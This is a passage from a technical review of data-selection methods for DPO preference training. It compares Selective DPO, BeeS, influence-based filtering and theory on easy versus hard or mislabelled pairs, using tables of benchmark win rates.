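If noise only shrinks margins, lowering beta is a simpler remedy than dropping pairs. At DPO's optimum, the difference between the two log-ratios is the inferred margin divided by beta. With a beta of 0.1, a true margin of 2 should produce a difference of 20, but the shrunken margin of 0.54 produces 5.4. Lowering beta to 0.027 would restore the difference to 20 without discarding any data. If shrinkage were the only problem, the gains from selection should be largest at a high beta and mostly disappear at a low one. Gao and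 colleagues trained at 0.01 and still found that the hard pairs did harm, so uniform shrinkage can't fully explain the harm. Noise that affects some kinds of pair more than others would distort what the model learns, and changing beta could not correct that.

### Combining two margins in BeeS

BeeS ranks pairs by combining two margins, an implicit one from the warmed-up 3B Llama model and an external one from an 8B Skywork reward model. Because the two margins are nearly uncorrelated, Deng and colleagues expect a pair that scores well on both to be a safer choice than one that scores very well on only one.

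They first turn each margin into a rough probability that the label is right. Margins of −2 or less become 0, margins above an upper limit become 1, and those in between lie on a straight line. They set the upper limit for each source so that only a few pairs exceed it. If the two probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the combined score is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

This is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. The pairs with the highest combined scores form the training set.

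A strong margin from one source can make up for a weak margin from the other, so the formula is less strict than Deng and colleagues suggest. They describe the combination as strict because a low margin from either source pushes a pair down the ranking. Suppose the upper limit is 8 for both sources. A pair with margins of 5 and 5 has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7, and a combined score of 0.84. A pair with margins of 7.5 and 1 has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, and a combined score of 0.89, so it ranks higher. Only a margin of −2 or below rules a pair out regardless of the other margin.

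The straight line is also a crude way to turn a margin into a probability. With the same limits, a margin of zero gives a 0.2 probability that the label is right, when it should give 0.5. The combined score is best treated as a ranking, as Deng and colleagues do.

### Small selections from three datasets

Deng and colleagues compared pairs from both ends and the middle of the margin range. After removing outliers, they selected 2,000 pairs from each region, trained a 3B Llama model on each selection, and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers. The table gives the win rates, which for UltraFeedback come from the original AlpacaEval, not version 2.

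| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with the highest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| 2,000 with implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| 2,000 with the most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| 2,000 with the highest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with the most negative external margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
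| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

There is strong evidence that the most negative pairs are harmful. Training on them instead of random pairs lowers scores by 27 points on TL;DR, 52 on Anthropic HH and 46 on UltraFeedback. Training on pairs near zero lowers scores by only 3 to 6 points, so most of the harm comes from the most negative pairs.

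The second claim is that a developer should keep *only* the pairs with the highest implicit margins. That works on Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback but fails on TL;DR, where training on those pairs scored 16 points lower than training on random pairs and 12 points lower than training on pairs with margins near zero. With 400 test prompts, the sampling error on each score is at most 2.5 points, but each score comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

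It isn't clear why TL;DR is different. Pairs at both ends of its margin range produced worse models than pairs in the middle, which could happen if a large margin of either sign mostly reflected some peculiarity of the pair, such as a big difference in length between the two summaries. Comparing summary lengths across the three groups would test this. Another possible cause is that the TL;DR models were trained with a beta of 0.5 instead of 0.1. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new dataset will behave like TL;DR, so it's safer to run a small trial before relying on high implicit margins alone.

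On Anthropic HH, training on the pairs with the highest external margins gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's unfamiliarity with that kind of dialogue. BeeS was the best or second-best selection method on every dataset. On TL;DR, it did 17 points better than external margins and 53 points better than implicit margins. This is a surprisingly large gain from combining two much weaker rankings, so the run would be worth repeating before drawing conclusions from it.

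Qi and colleagues found that the lowest-margin tenth of UltraFeedback slightly beat a random tenth, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse on the most negative pairs here. Their scorer had much more preference training, on different data, so it may have given its lowest margins to different pairs. Their selection was also about three times as large.

### Larger selections and repeated rounds

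Deng and colleagues also tried external margins and BeeS in the experiments described earlier, where they trained 8B Llama 3 models on 6,000 pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Rewritten responses" means the version of UltraFeedback in which the Instruct model wrote the responses and a reward model chose between them.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Rewritten responses, base | Rewritten responses, Instruct |
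|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random 6,000 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Highest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Highest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

On the original UltraFeedback, BeeS scores only 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than implicit margins alone. On the rewritten responses, external margins do better than implicit ones, and BeeS scores about one point higher than external margins alone. Combining the two therefore mainly protects against relying on the worse source, which is still useful because the better source changes with the dataset.

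Random selections do clearly worse than the full dataset in three of the four columns. A shorter run does not help by itself in these experiments, though it did in some of Qi and colleagues' results, so the gains from BeeS must come from which pairs it keeps. Deng and colleagues also trained with three other preference losses, IPO, KTO and SLiC. The same 6,000 pairs beat the full dataset with all three, by more than 12 points for IPO.

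They also applied BeeS to iterative DPO, in which a model trains in rounds on its own new answers. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. The baseline trained on all 20,000 pairs, and BeeS kept 5,000.

| Model after three rounds | Pairs per round | Length-controlled | Raw | Average answer length |
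|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 20,000 | 29.0 | 30.9 | 2,736 |
| | 5,000 (BeeS) | 32.3 | 33.9 | 2,565 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 20,000 | 44.5 | 53.1 | 2,860 |
| | 5,000 (BeeS) | 48.5 | 55.0 | 2,774 |

Deng and colleagues' introduction gives the last model a raw win rate of 48.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 55.0%, but their table has the two numbers swapped. The table is more likely to be right, because in it length control raises the scores of models that write short answers and lowers the scores of models that write long ones, as it should.

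Training worked better without three-quarters of the pairs, even though every pair already had the largest external margin available among five answers. The base model took time to benefit and was 1.3 points behind the baseline after the first round.

BeeS cuts the number of training pairs per round from 20,000 to 5,000, but it reduces computation by a smaller proportion. Writing the answers took about 1.5 hours per round and scoring them about 2 hours, and BeeS needs both for all 20,000 prompts. Two epochs on all of UltraFeedback took 9 hours, so training on 20,000 pairs should take about 3 hours and training on 5,000 about 45 minutes. BeeS would then shorten a round by about a third, not counting the time needed to compute implicit margins.

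### Difficulty as a gap in reward

Several groups have tested the rule with difficulty defined by an outside measure of quality. Wibisono and colleagues assumed access to a perfect reward model and called a pair easy if the true rewards of its two responses were far apart. They compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Training on easier pairs produced better models in all three, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. Easier pairs kept their advantage when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

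If the perfect reward model also decides the labels, no pair has its labels reversed, so easy pairs must help for some reason other than the removal of errors. This lends some support to the capacity argument, as does the larger effect in smaller models.

But a pair's reward gap can differ from the trainee's own margin. If the trainee has learned to favor something in a poor answer, the pair can have a negative implicit margin even when the other answer is excellent. Wibisono and colleagues' rule would keep that pair, while Selective DPO would drop it. The results from Wibisono and colleagues therefore support dropping pairs with small reward gaps, but they provide little evidence about pairs that the trainee confidently gets wrong.

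Other studies also found that pairs with larger reward gaps train better models. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a statistical reason. They calculate that the loss on a finite dataset is likely to stray less from its expected value when the differences in reward are large and consistent. Reward models trained on pairs filtered this way were more accurate, and the result also held for DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell steadily as the gaps narrowed.

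In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Selective DPO as an inspiration for their filter. They made 10,000 pairs of charts in which a small change alters the right answer to a question, and treated pairs that look very similar as hard. On CharXiv, a test that uses charts from scientific papers, a 7B Qwen model scored 61.4% before training. Training on all the pairs raised the score to 67.1%, while training on the easier half raised it to 69.3% and training on the harder half raised it only to 61.8%. Performance was best when they kept the easiest 40%.

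When the researchers also changed details that had nothing to do with the question, such as colours, the pattern reversed. The model now did worse after training on the charts that looked most different than on the most similar ones (64.6% against 66.8% on descriptive questions). In this second dataset, a large visual difference often came from irrelevant changes and no longer made a pair easy. A measure of difficulty that works on one dataset can mislead on another, even when the two differ only in how they were made.

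### How much of the gain is longer answers

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, which they suspect comes from a bias in the data. The 9–16% improvement they report is in raw win rate, where the gains over ordinary DPO are 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. Controlling for length reduces these gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points. On Gemma and Qwen, Selective DPO beat the rival methods SimPO and WPO in raw win rate but was only comparable with them in length-controlled win rate.

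BeeS shows a similar difference in the single-round experiments, where its advantage over the full dataset averages 3.8 points in raw win rate and 2.4 with length control. But in iterative DPO, models trained on the selected pairs gave slightly shorter answers than those trained on the full set, and their gains were larger with length control. Selecting easy pairs doesn't always make a model wordier, and the effect seems to depend on the starting pairs.

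Pang and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to Selective DPO on this point. They reran it as a baseline for their own method, using the validation losses that Gao and colleagues had released and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
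| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

For Llama, the raw win rate almost doubles while the length-controlled rate falls slightly, which suggests that nearly all of the gain comes from longer answers. Length-controlled scores also fall for Mistral, the model on which Gao and colleagues reported their largest improvement.

This rerun calls for caution because Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their scores are far below the usual ones for every method, including ordinary DPO. In a further test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO scored 3.3% with length control, against 19.5% for DPO. That model starts above 20% by the usual judge, so it probably broke down in training, and the result looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the rule. Even so, Selective DPO's improvement with length control is the result that most needs independent replication.

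Dropping the hardest pairs can also harm abilities that win rates on chat prompts don't measure. Mistral trained with Selective DPO on half of UltraFeedback scored less than half as high on a test of school mathematics as Mistral trained with ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% recovered most of the loss.

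## Keeping the middle of the range

Keeping the middle of the difficulty range means dropping both the easiest and the hardest pairs, but "the middle" can be defined in two ways. It can mean margins near zero, where the two responses score almost equally, or the middle percentiles of a dataset's margins, which may all be positive.

### Near zero or near the median

Suppose a scorer gives nine pairs these margins, split here into thirds:

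```
-0.6   -0.1   0.3   |   0.9   1.4   1.8   |   2.5   3.2   4.7
```

Selecting the three pairs closest to zero gives the first three, and selecting the middle third gives the next three, so the two selections have no pair in common. In this dataset, the pairs closest to zero are also the hardest third, so the first rule selects the same pairs as Qi and colleagues would. The second rule keeps only pairs that the scorer already ranks in the same order as the labels.

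The two rules select similar pairs when the margins centre on zero, as they roughly do after light preference training. More training raises most margins, especially on pairs the scorer has trained on, and the rules then select increasingly different pairs.

Little evidence supports keeping the pairs near zero. When Deng and colleagues tried it, the resulting models did slightly worse than models trained on random pairs on all three datasets. The main case for the middle percentiles comes from Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who did not start from difficulty.

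### Influence on held-out pairs

Zhang and colleagues start from influence, an estimate of how much training on one pair would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. If the validation loss has a similar gradient to the loss on pair $d$, a small training step on that pair lowers the validation loss too. The estimate is therefore the dot product of the two gradients:

$$\text{influence}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d)$$

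The value is positive when the pair and the validation set push the model in similar directions, and negative when they push it in opposite ones. The full formula also contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which is too large to compute for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which filtered human preferences for training a reward model, found that this shortcut was better at identifying helpful pairs but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones.

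For DPO, the influence of a pair splits into two parts. Write $u$ for the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and $V$ for the average of the same direction over the validation pairs, each weighted by its own gradient factor. Then

$$\text{influence}(d) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(V \cdot u)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on how hard the pair is, while $V \cdot u$ depends on whether the pair teaches what the validation pairs teach. Pairs of very different difficulty can therefore have the same influence, as in this invented example, which leaves out the shared $\beta$:

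| Pair | Margin | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ | Agreement $V \cdot u$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 5.0 | 0.0067 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Undecided | 0.1 | 0.475 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| Misranked | −2.5 | 0.924 | 0.725 | 0.67 |

So medium influence is not the same as medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues note that pairs the model has learned well have almost no influence, which puts them in the medium group, and that these pairs count as good training data.

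### The probing experiment

To find out which pairs help, Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO on the training pairs for five epochs. After each epoch, they computed every training pair's influence, split the pairs into thirds, and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third.

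- On the third with the lowest influence, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- On the third with the highest influence, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.
- On the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

The average margin can grow while the average loss rises. If two test pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06 because the first pair's loss falls by only 0.31 while the second's rises by 1.81. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-influence pairs make the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences.

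The low-influence result is expected, because that third includes the pairs that raise the validation loss. The high-influence result may have a simpler cause. A dot product grows with the size of the gradients, so the high-influence third contains many pairs that change the model a lot at each step. The test loss fell at first, so a shorter run or a lower learning rate might have made this the best third.

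In a second version of the experiment, the three groups overlapped and each held 60% of the pairs. Training on the top 60% removes only the low end, and training on the bottom 60% removes only the high end, so this version comes closer to testing each cut separately. Again, training on the low group was unhelpful and training on the high group led to overfitting. This is some evidence for both cuts, but the experiment only tested cuts by influence on small models, and it measured results by the loss on 300 pairs.

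Zhang and colleagues turn this finding into a rule they call the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair if its influence lies between a lower and an upper percentile. Their theoretical reason for the rule is that if some validation labels are wrong, measured influence correlates less well with true influence, so the pairs with the highest measured influence are less likely to be the best ones.

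Noise is a reason to distrust extreme scores, but it doesn't imply that the scores identify the middle better, so the argument for keeping the middle has to rest on the experiments. Suppose measured and true influence follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7. Then about 66% of the pairs measured in the top third truly belong there, compared with only about 44% of the pairs measured in the middle third.

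### A cheaper substitute

Computing exact influence is too slow for large models, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with two scores that need only forward passes. They call the combined rule LossDiff-IRM, for loss difference and implicit reward margin.

1. Hold out 20% of the preference pairs as a validation set.
2. Train a copy of the model with DPO on the other 80% for one epoch.
3. Train a second copy on the validation pairs.
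4. For each training pair, subtract its loss under the second copy from its loss under the first. This is the loss difference.
5. Compute the pair's implicit margin under the first copy.
6. Keep the pair only if both scores fall in their middle ranges, typically the middle 80%.
7. Train the model for two epochs on the pairs that remain.

The loss difference approximates a pair's influence. If the second copy were just one gradient step of size $\eta$ away from the first, taken on the validation loss, the loss on a pair would fall by about $\eta$ times the pair's influence. Real training takes many steps, and Zhang and colleagues present the derivation only as a local approximation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied a similar idea to instruction tuning in *DavIR*, where they scored examples by the relative drop in their loss during fine-tuning and linked that score to DPO's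 implicit reward.

The loss difference is also closely related to the score Gao and colleagues use. If the second copy starts from the trainee's original weights, the subtracted loss is a validation loss, since it comes from a model trained on other pairs in the same dataset. A high validation loss makes the loss difference low, so cutting the bottom tenth removes many of the same pairs that Selective DPO would drop.

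On the probing set, the loss difference had a correlation of 0.77 with exact influence for the Qwen model after early training, somewhat higher than the 0.67 for the implicit margin on Llama. Combining the two scores brought the selection closer to the one made by exact influence. After one epoch, the overlap was 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either score alone. By the fifth epoch, it had fallen to 0.67 for both models. If the exact rule keeps 60% of the pairs, chance would give an overlap of 0.60, so 0.67 is a weak match.

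The substitute also differs from the exact rule on very easy pairs. The exact rule keeps them because their exact influence is in the middle of the range, while the substitute removes them because their implicit margin is at the top.

### Results on larger models

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs and held out 12,227. The rule kept 64% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia 2.8B, and 52% and 56% for two smaller Pythia models. Keeping only pairs in the middle 80% on both scores would leave 64% if the scores were unrelated, so the pairs that are extreme on one score seem to differ from those that are extreme on the other.

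Every row in the table uses DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of the same model before DPO, so the results are not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 results in earlier sections.

| Training pairs | Share | Llama, UltraFeedback test | Llama, AlpacaEval | Qwen, UltraFeedback test | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.6 | 78.4 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
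| Random | 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Middle by implicit margin | 80% | 76.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Middle by loss difference | 80% | 82.4 | 84.4 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Middle by both | 64% | 84.0 | 87.1 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| Pairs dropped by the combined rule | 36% | 64.3 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 58.3 |

Across these tests and two others, the combined rule beat training on all the pairs by an average of 8.8 points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen. With 805 or 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about 1.5 points or less, so chance variation in the prompts doesn't explain gains of this size. Zhang and colleagues call the win rates length-controlled, but they only told the judge to ignore length and capped answers at 512 tokens. They didn't use AlpacaEval 2's statistical adjustment for length, so longer answers may still account for part of the gain.

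The third row directly tests keeping pairs of middling difficulty. Removing the tenth of pairs with the highest implicit margins and the tenth with the lowest left both 8B models within about a point of training on everything, but the same rule raised win rates by 5 to 9 points on the three Pythia models. The results may differ because the 8B scorers trained at a much higher learning rate on the same pairs they scored, which would make their margins less informative.

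Most of the gain on the 8B models comes from the loss difference, so it depends on the validation set. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the validation labels, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, only two points above its win rate when trained on all the pairs. Qwen's fell from 71.5% to 68.4%, but Qwen kept more than half of its gain.

Adding the margin to the loss difference still raised scores by 1.5 to 3.5 points, although the combined rule also kept fewer pairs. In one experiment, which trained Qwen with a different preference loss, SLiC, the two rules kept the same share of pairs. Qwen scored 67.6% on AlpacaEval with the combined rule and 65.3% with the loss difference alone.

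Some other selection methods came close to the combined rule. Keeping 64% of the pairs by external margin, using a fairly small reward model, gave AlpacaEval win rates of 83.8% for Llama and 69.4% for Qwen. On Qwen, the alignment-potential score roughly tied with the combined rule, and a method that builds new pairs from the model's own answers beat it with 74.1%.

### Which end does the harm

Training on the dropped pairs alone produced the worst models. A smaller dataset might be expected to do worse anyway, so the fair comparison is with random pairs. Zhang and colleagues came close to this comparison in another experiment, where they trained the same models on the 12,227 validation pairs, a representative sample with about 5,400 fewer pairs than the dropped set. On the two tests in the table, those models scored 7 to 12 points higher than the ones trained on the dropped pairs, so the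 rule is clearly removing pairs that are worse than average.

In the same experiment, Qwen scored 67.8% on AlpacaEval after training on the 12,227 random pairs, 3.9 points more than after training on all 48,908. About half of the combined rule's gain on that test could therefore come from training on less data. On the UltraFeedback test, the smaller sample brought almost no gain.

The dropped set mixes pairs from both ends of both scores, so its poor results can't show which end caused them. The threshold sweep can't show this either, because Zhang and colleagues always removed the same percentage from the top and bottom of both scores as they varied the cut from 0% to 30%. Win rates rose at first and then fell as the cuts grew stricter. If the scores are unrelated, cuts of 10%, 20% and 30% at each end leave 64%, 36% and 16% of the pairs, so the later decline may just reflect a shortage of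 data. Zhang and colleagues chose 10% after seeing these curves, which come from the same benchmarks as the main results, so the reported gains are probably slightly inflated.

An older experiment, in *β-DPO* (2024), tested the two ends separately. Wu, Xie and colleagues trained on Anthropic HH, ranked the pairs in every batch by gradient, and removed 20% of them: the top 20%, the bottom 20%, or 10% from each end. Removing only the top 20%, which are the hardest pairs and have the smallest margins, worked best, so discarding easy pairs in place of some of the hard ones made the results worse. Wu and colleagues think the hardest pairs are especially likely to have reversed labels.

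Their own method nevertheless favours the middle. It keeps 80% of each batch, choosing pairs at random but with a higher chance for those whose implicit margins are close to the running average. With beta fixed at 0.1, this filter raised the win rate of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from 26.2% to 29.0%, and of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 53.4%. A two-sided filter can thus beat no filter even when a one-sided cut would have done better. This may also explain the gains that Zhang and colleagues report, and repeating their experiment with only the lower cuts would show whether it does.

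Results for external margins are also evidence against removing the easiest pairs. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more between the two responses. Models trained on larger gaps consistently did better, so the middle set came second. Pang and colleagues found the same order when they divided UltraFeedback by the gap in ratings.

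### Data size and label quality as an explanation

Research on image classifiers had already found a case where the best examples to keep can switch between easy and hard ones. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple linear classifier. A "teacher" vector labels random points by which side of a boundary they fall on, and a "student" learns from a selected subset of them. The closer a point is to the boundary, the harder it is.

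Keeping the hard points gave the lowest error when there were many examples per dimension. When there were few, keeping the easy points was better, and keeping the hard ones was worse than choosing at random. Easy points show roughly where the boundary is, and hard points determine its exact position, which helps only a student that has already learned roughly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a neural network on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

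They use "hard" differently from Qi and colleagues. When the teacher ranks the points, every label is right and no margin is negative, so the hardest points are those with margins near zero, which is the first meaning of "middle" above. The result gives no reason to select pairs that a scorer confidently misranks. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), also argues that selection by score generally works badly when it keeps 30% of the data or less, and Qi and colleagues keep only a tenth.

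*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds wrong labels to a similar linear model. It proves that when data are plentiful and the scorer is excellent, keeping the hard examples is best if the labels are also excellent, and keeping the easy ones is best if the labels are poor. The proof covers every rule that keeps a given share of the data and treats both sides of the boundary alike. Some of these rules keep a middle band, so a middle band is never best under these conditions. In simulations that compared hard examples with random ones, keeping all the data was best unless the data were plentiful and the labels good.

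Dohmatob (2026) shows in *Hard Way, The Only Way* that when correctly labelled data are plentiful, the best training set for a linear model with $N$ dimensions consists of only the $2N$ hardest examples, however many are available. This selection improves on full-data training with a loss such as squared error, for which the model's error shrinks slowly as data accumulate. The result is a poor guide to DPO because DPO's loss falls off exponentially at large margins, which puts it outside the class of losses for which Dohmatob describes that slow rate.

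These theories suggest that rival findings could all be right in their own conditions, with hard pairs working better in large, clean datasets and easy pairs in small or noisy ones. But Qi and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback beat random pairs, and Deng and colleagues found the same for the easiest tenth. Since both used the same dataset, their disagreement more likely comes from differences in the scorer, the model being trained and the training settings.

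It is also unclear how much data would count as plentiful. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, and an 8B model has over 100,000 times as many parameters. By that ratio the data are extremely scarce, so under the theory, easy pairs should work better, as Gao and colleagues found when they kept the easier half. However, a pretrained model may need to learn only a few new distinctions, and 61,000 pairs could be plenty for that.

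The closest test on preference data is from Wibisono and colleagues, who used a perfect reward model that largely removed the problem of bad scores. The theory predicts that harder pairs should have worked better there if preference data were plentiful by its measure, but easier pairs did. Either current preference datasets are too small for the theory to favor harder pairs, or the linear theory doesn't describe DPO. To tell which, researchers could take one dataset, reverse a known share of its labels, and compare equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and random pairs at several dataset sizes.

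## Telling mislabelled pairs from hard ones

A mislabelled pair can have the same margin, and therefore the same loss, as a correctly labelled pair that the scorer gets wrong. Suppose one pair has a margin of −2.5 because the labeller picked the wrong response, and another has a margin of −2.5 because the scorer can't do the addition needed to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Both have a loss of 2.58. A developer would want to correct or drop the mislabelled pair, but might want to keep the addition pair, especially if the model needs to improve at arithmetic.

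A developer can still use a pair's loss to estimate how likely the pair is to be mislabelled, if the scorer's probabilities are trustworthy and the developer knows roughly how common labelling errors are.

### The chance that a label is wrong

Suppose the scorer, without seeing the label, gives a probability $p$ that response $y_w$ is the better one. For a calibrated scorer, this means that when $p$ is 0.8, $y_w$ really is better 80% of the time. Suppose also that labellers reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random. A pair can then have $y_w$ as its chosen response in two ways. Either $y_w$ is better and the labeller got it right, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, or it is worse and the labeller got it wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule,

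$$P(\text{mislabelled}) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-p)}{\varepsilon(1-p) + (1-\varepsilon)p}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), the chance that a pair is mislabelled is 0.6% at $p = 0.95$, 10% at $p = 0.5$ and 68% at $p = 0.05$, so nearly a third of the labels are right even at $p = 0.05$. A wrong label becomes more likely than a right one when $p$ falls below $\varepsilon$. For a calibrated scorer, $p = \sigma(m)$, so this threshold corresponds to a margin of about −2.2, or a loss of 2.3.

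The 10% is only an illustration. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated error rates for several public datasets, and they vary widely. The table shows the formula's results at three of those rates.

| Dataset | Estimated error rate | At $p = 0.95$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Anthropic HH | 39.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 92% |
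| SHP | 47.8% | 4.6% | 47.8% | 95% |

The estimate for SHP implies that its labels are barely more accurate than chance. That is hard to believe, because a reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on a random tenth of SHP ranked 69% of RewardBench pairs correctly. Still, the same loss can mean quite different things in different datasets.

Labelling errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two examples. In one, the request is to move a meeting to 10 AM, and one response moves it to 2 PM. In the other, the choice is between practical help and emotional reassurance. Labellers will nearly always agree about the meeting, but may well disagree about the reassurance. If most errors are on close calls like that, a pair that a good scorer finds clear-cut is less likely to be mislabelled than the average error rate implies. If 2% of clear-cut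 pairs are mislabelled, the chance of a wrong label at $p = 0.05$ falls from 68% to 28%.

A scorer trained on noisy labels also learns to predict the label instead of the truth. With 10% random errors, the probability that a label favours $y_w$ is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which can't go below 0.1. If such a scorer gives the label a probability of 0.2, the true $p$ is 0.125 and the chance of an error is 44%. Using 0.2 as $p$ would give 31%. Margins also depend on beta and the length of training, so a developer needs some verified labels to convert margins into probabilities.

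### Where the scorer is systematically wrong

The calculation fails badly on topics where the scorer is confident but wrong. Suppose a scorer is weak at arithmetic and rates long, confident working above a short, correct answer. Among the maths pairs where it gives $y_w$ a 5% chance of being better, $y_w$ might actually be better 80% of the time. With 10% of labels wrong, only 2.7% of these pairs are mislabelled, although the formula gives 68%. A developer who flipped the labels on all these pairs would introduce 36 errors for each one corrected.

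The same weakness also makes some mislabelled pairs look easy. When this scorer gives $y_w$ a 95% chance of being better, $y_w$ is better only 20% of the time, and 31% of those pairs are mislabelled.

A milder failure occurs when the scorer barely knows a language. If the scorer's preference between two Filipino translations is no better than a guess, its margin carries no information, and the chance of a wrong label is 10% however high the loss is. A scorer can be well calibrated over a whole dataset and still fail in either of these ways on a small part of it.

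In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset and used the model's own margin during training to estimate which pairs they had reversed. A randomly chosen reversed pair looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with equal spread, only about 42% of the most suspicious fifth would be reversed pairs, so a developer who dropped that fifth would lose more good labels than bad ones.

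The true figure is probably somewhat better, because some of the untouched pairs have natural errors, and correctly flagging them is counted as a mistake. Cho and colleagues also caution that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference model share systematic errors.

### What the hardest pairs contain

Gao and colleagues examined nine pairs from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, ranked by validation loss for Mistral-7B. Three have the lowest losses, three have the highest, and three are near the 0.6 quantile, where about 60% of pairs have lower losses. That is roughly where the win rate starts to fall in easy-to-hard training.

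The three pairs near the 0.6 quantile all have correct labels. One prompt is the long sum described at the start of the report. Another is a request for a Filipino translation of a Japanese sentence about prosecutors under investigation. The third is a question about whether cheerleaders who are cheering at a sporting event could be lying down in a locker room, and the rejected response is wrong because it claims that it is impossible to tell. Gao and colleagues think the arithmetic and the translation are probably difficult for a 7B model.

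At the top of the range, they judge two of the three labels to be wrong. One is for the ferry pair described earlier. The other is for a prompt with three answer options, about whether a sentence on paying for World Cup tickets follows from a passage. The rejected response is a plain "Yes", while the chosen one talks enthusiastically about passports and money without picking an option.

This pair also shows how a wrong label can produce a very high loss. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response has a childish, excitable voice. The chosen World Cup response has much the same voice, so a scorer that has learned from the other pairs to give that voice low scores would score the chosen response far below the rejected one.

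Nine pairs are too few to establish an error rate, but they fit the calculation above, with mislabelled pairs the most difficult and correctly labelled but demanding pairs below them. Keeping only the easiest 60% of this dataset discards both kinds.

### Flipping and smoothing the labels

Gao and colleagues argue that labelling errors are not the main reason hard pairs do harm. Part of their evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla set did not stop the win rate from falling.

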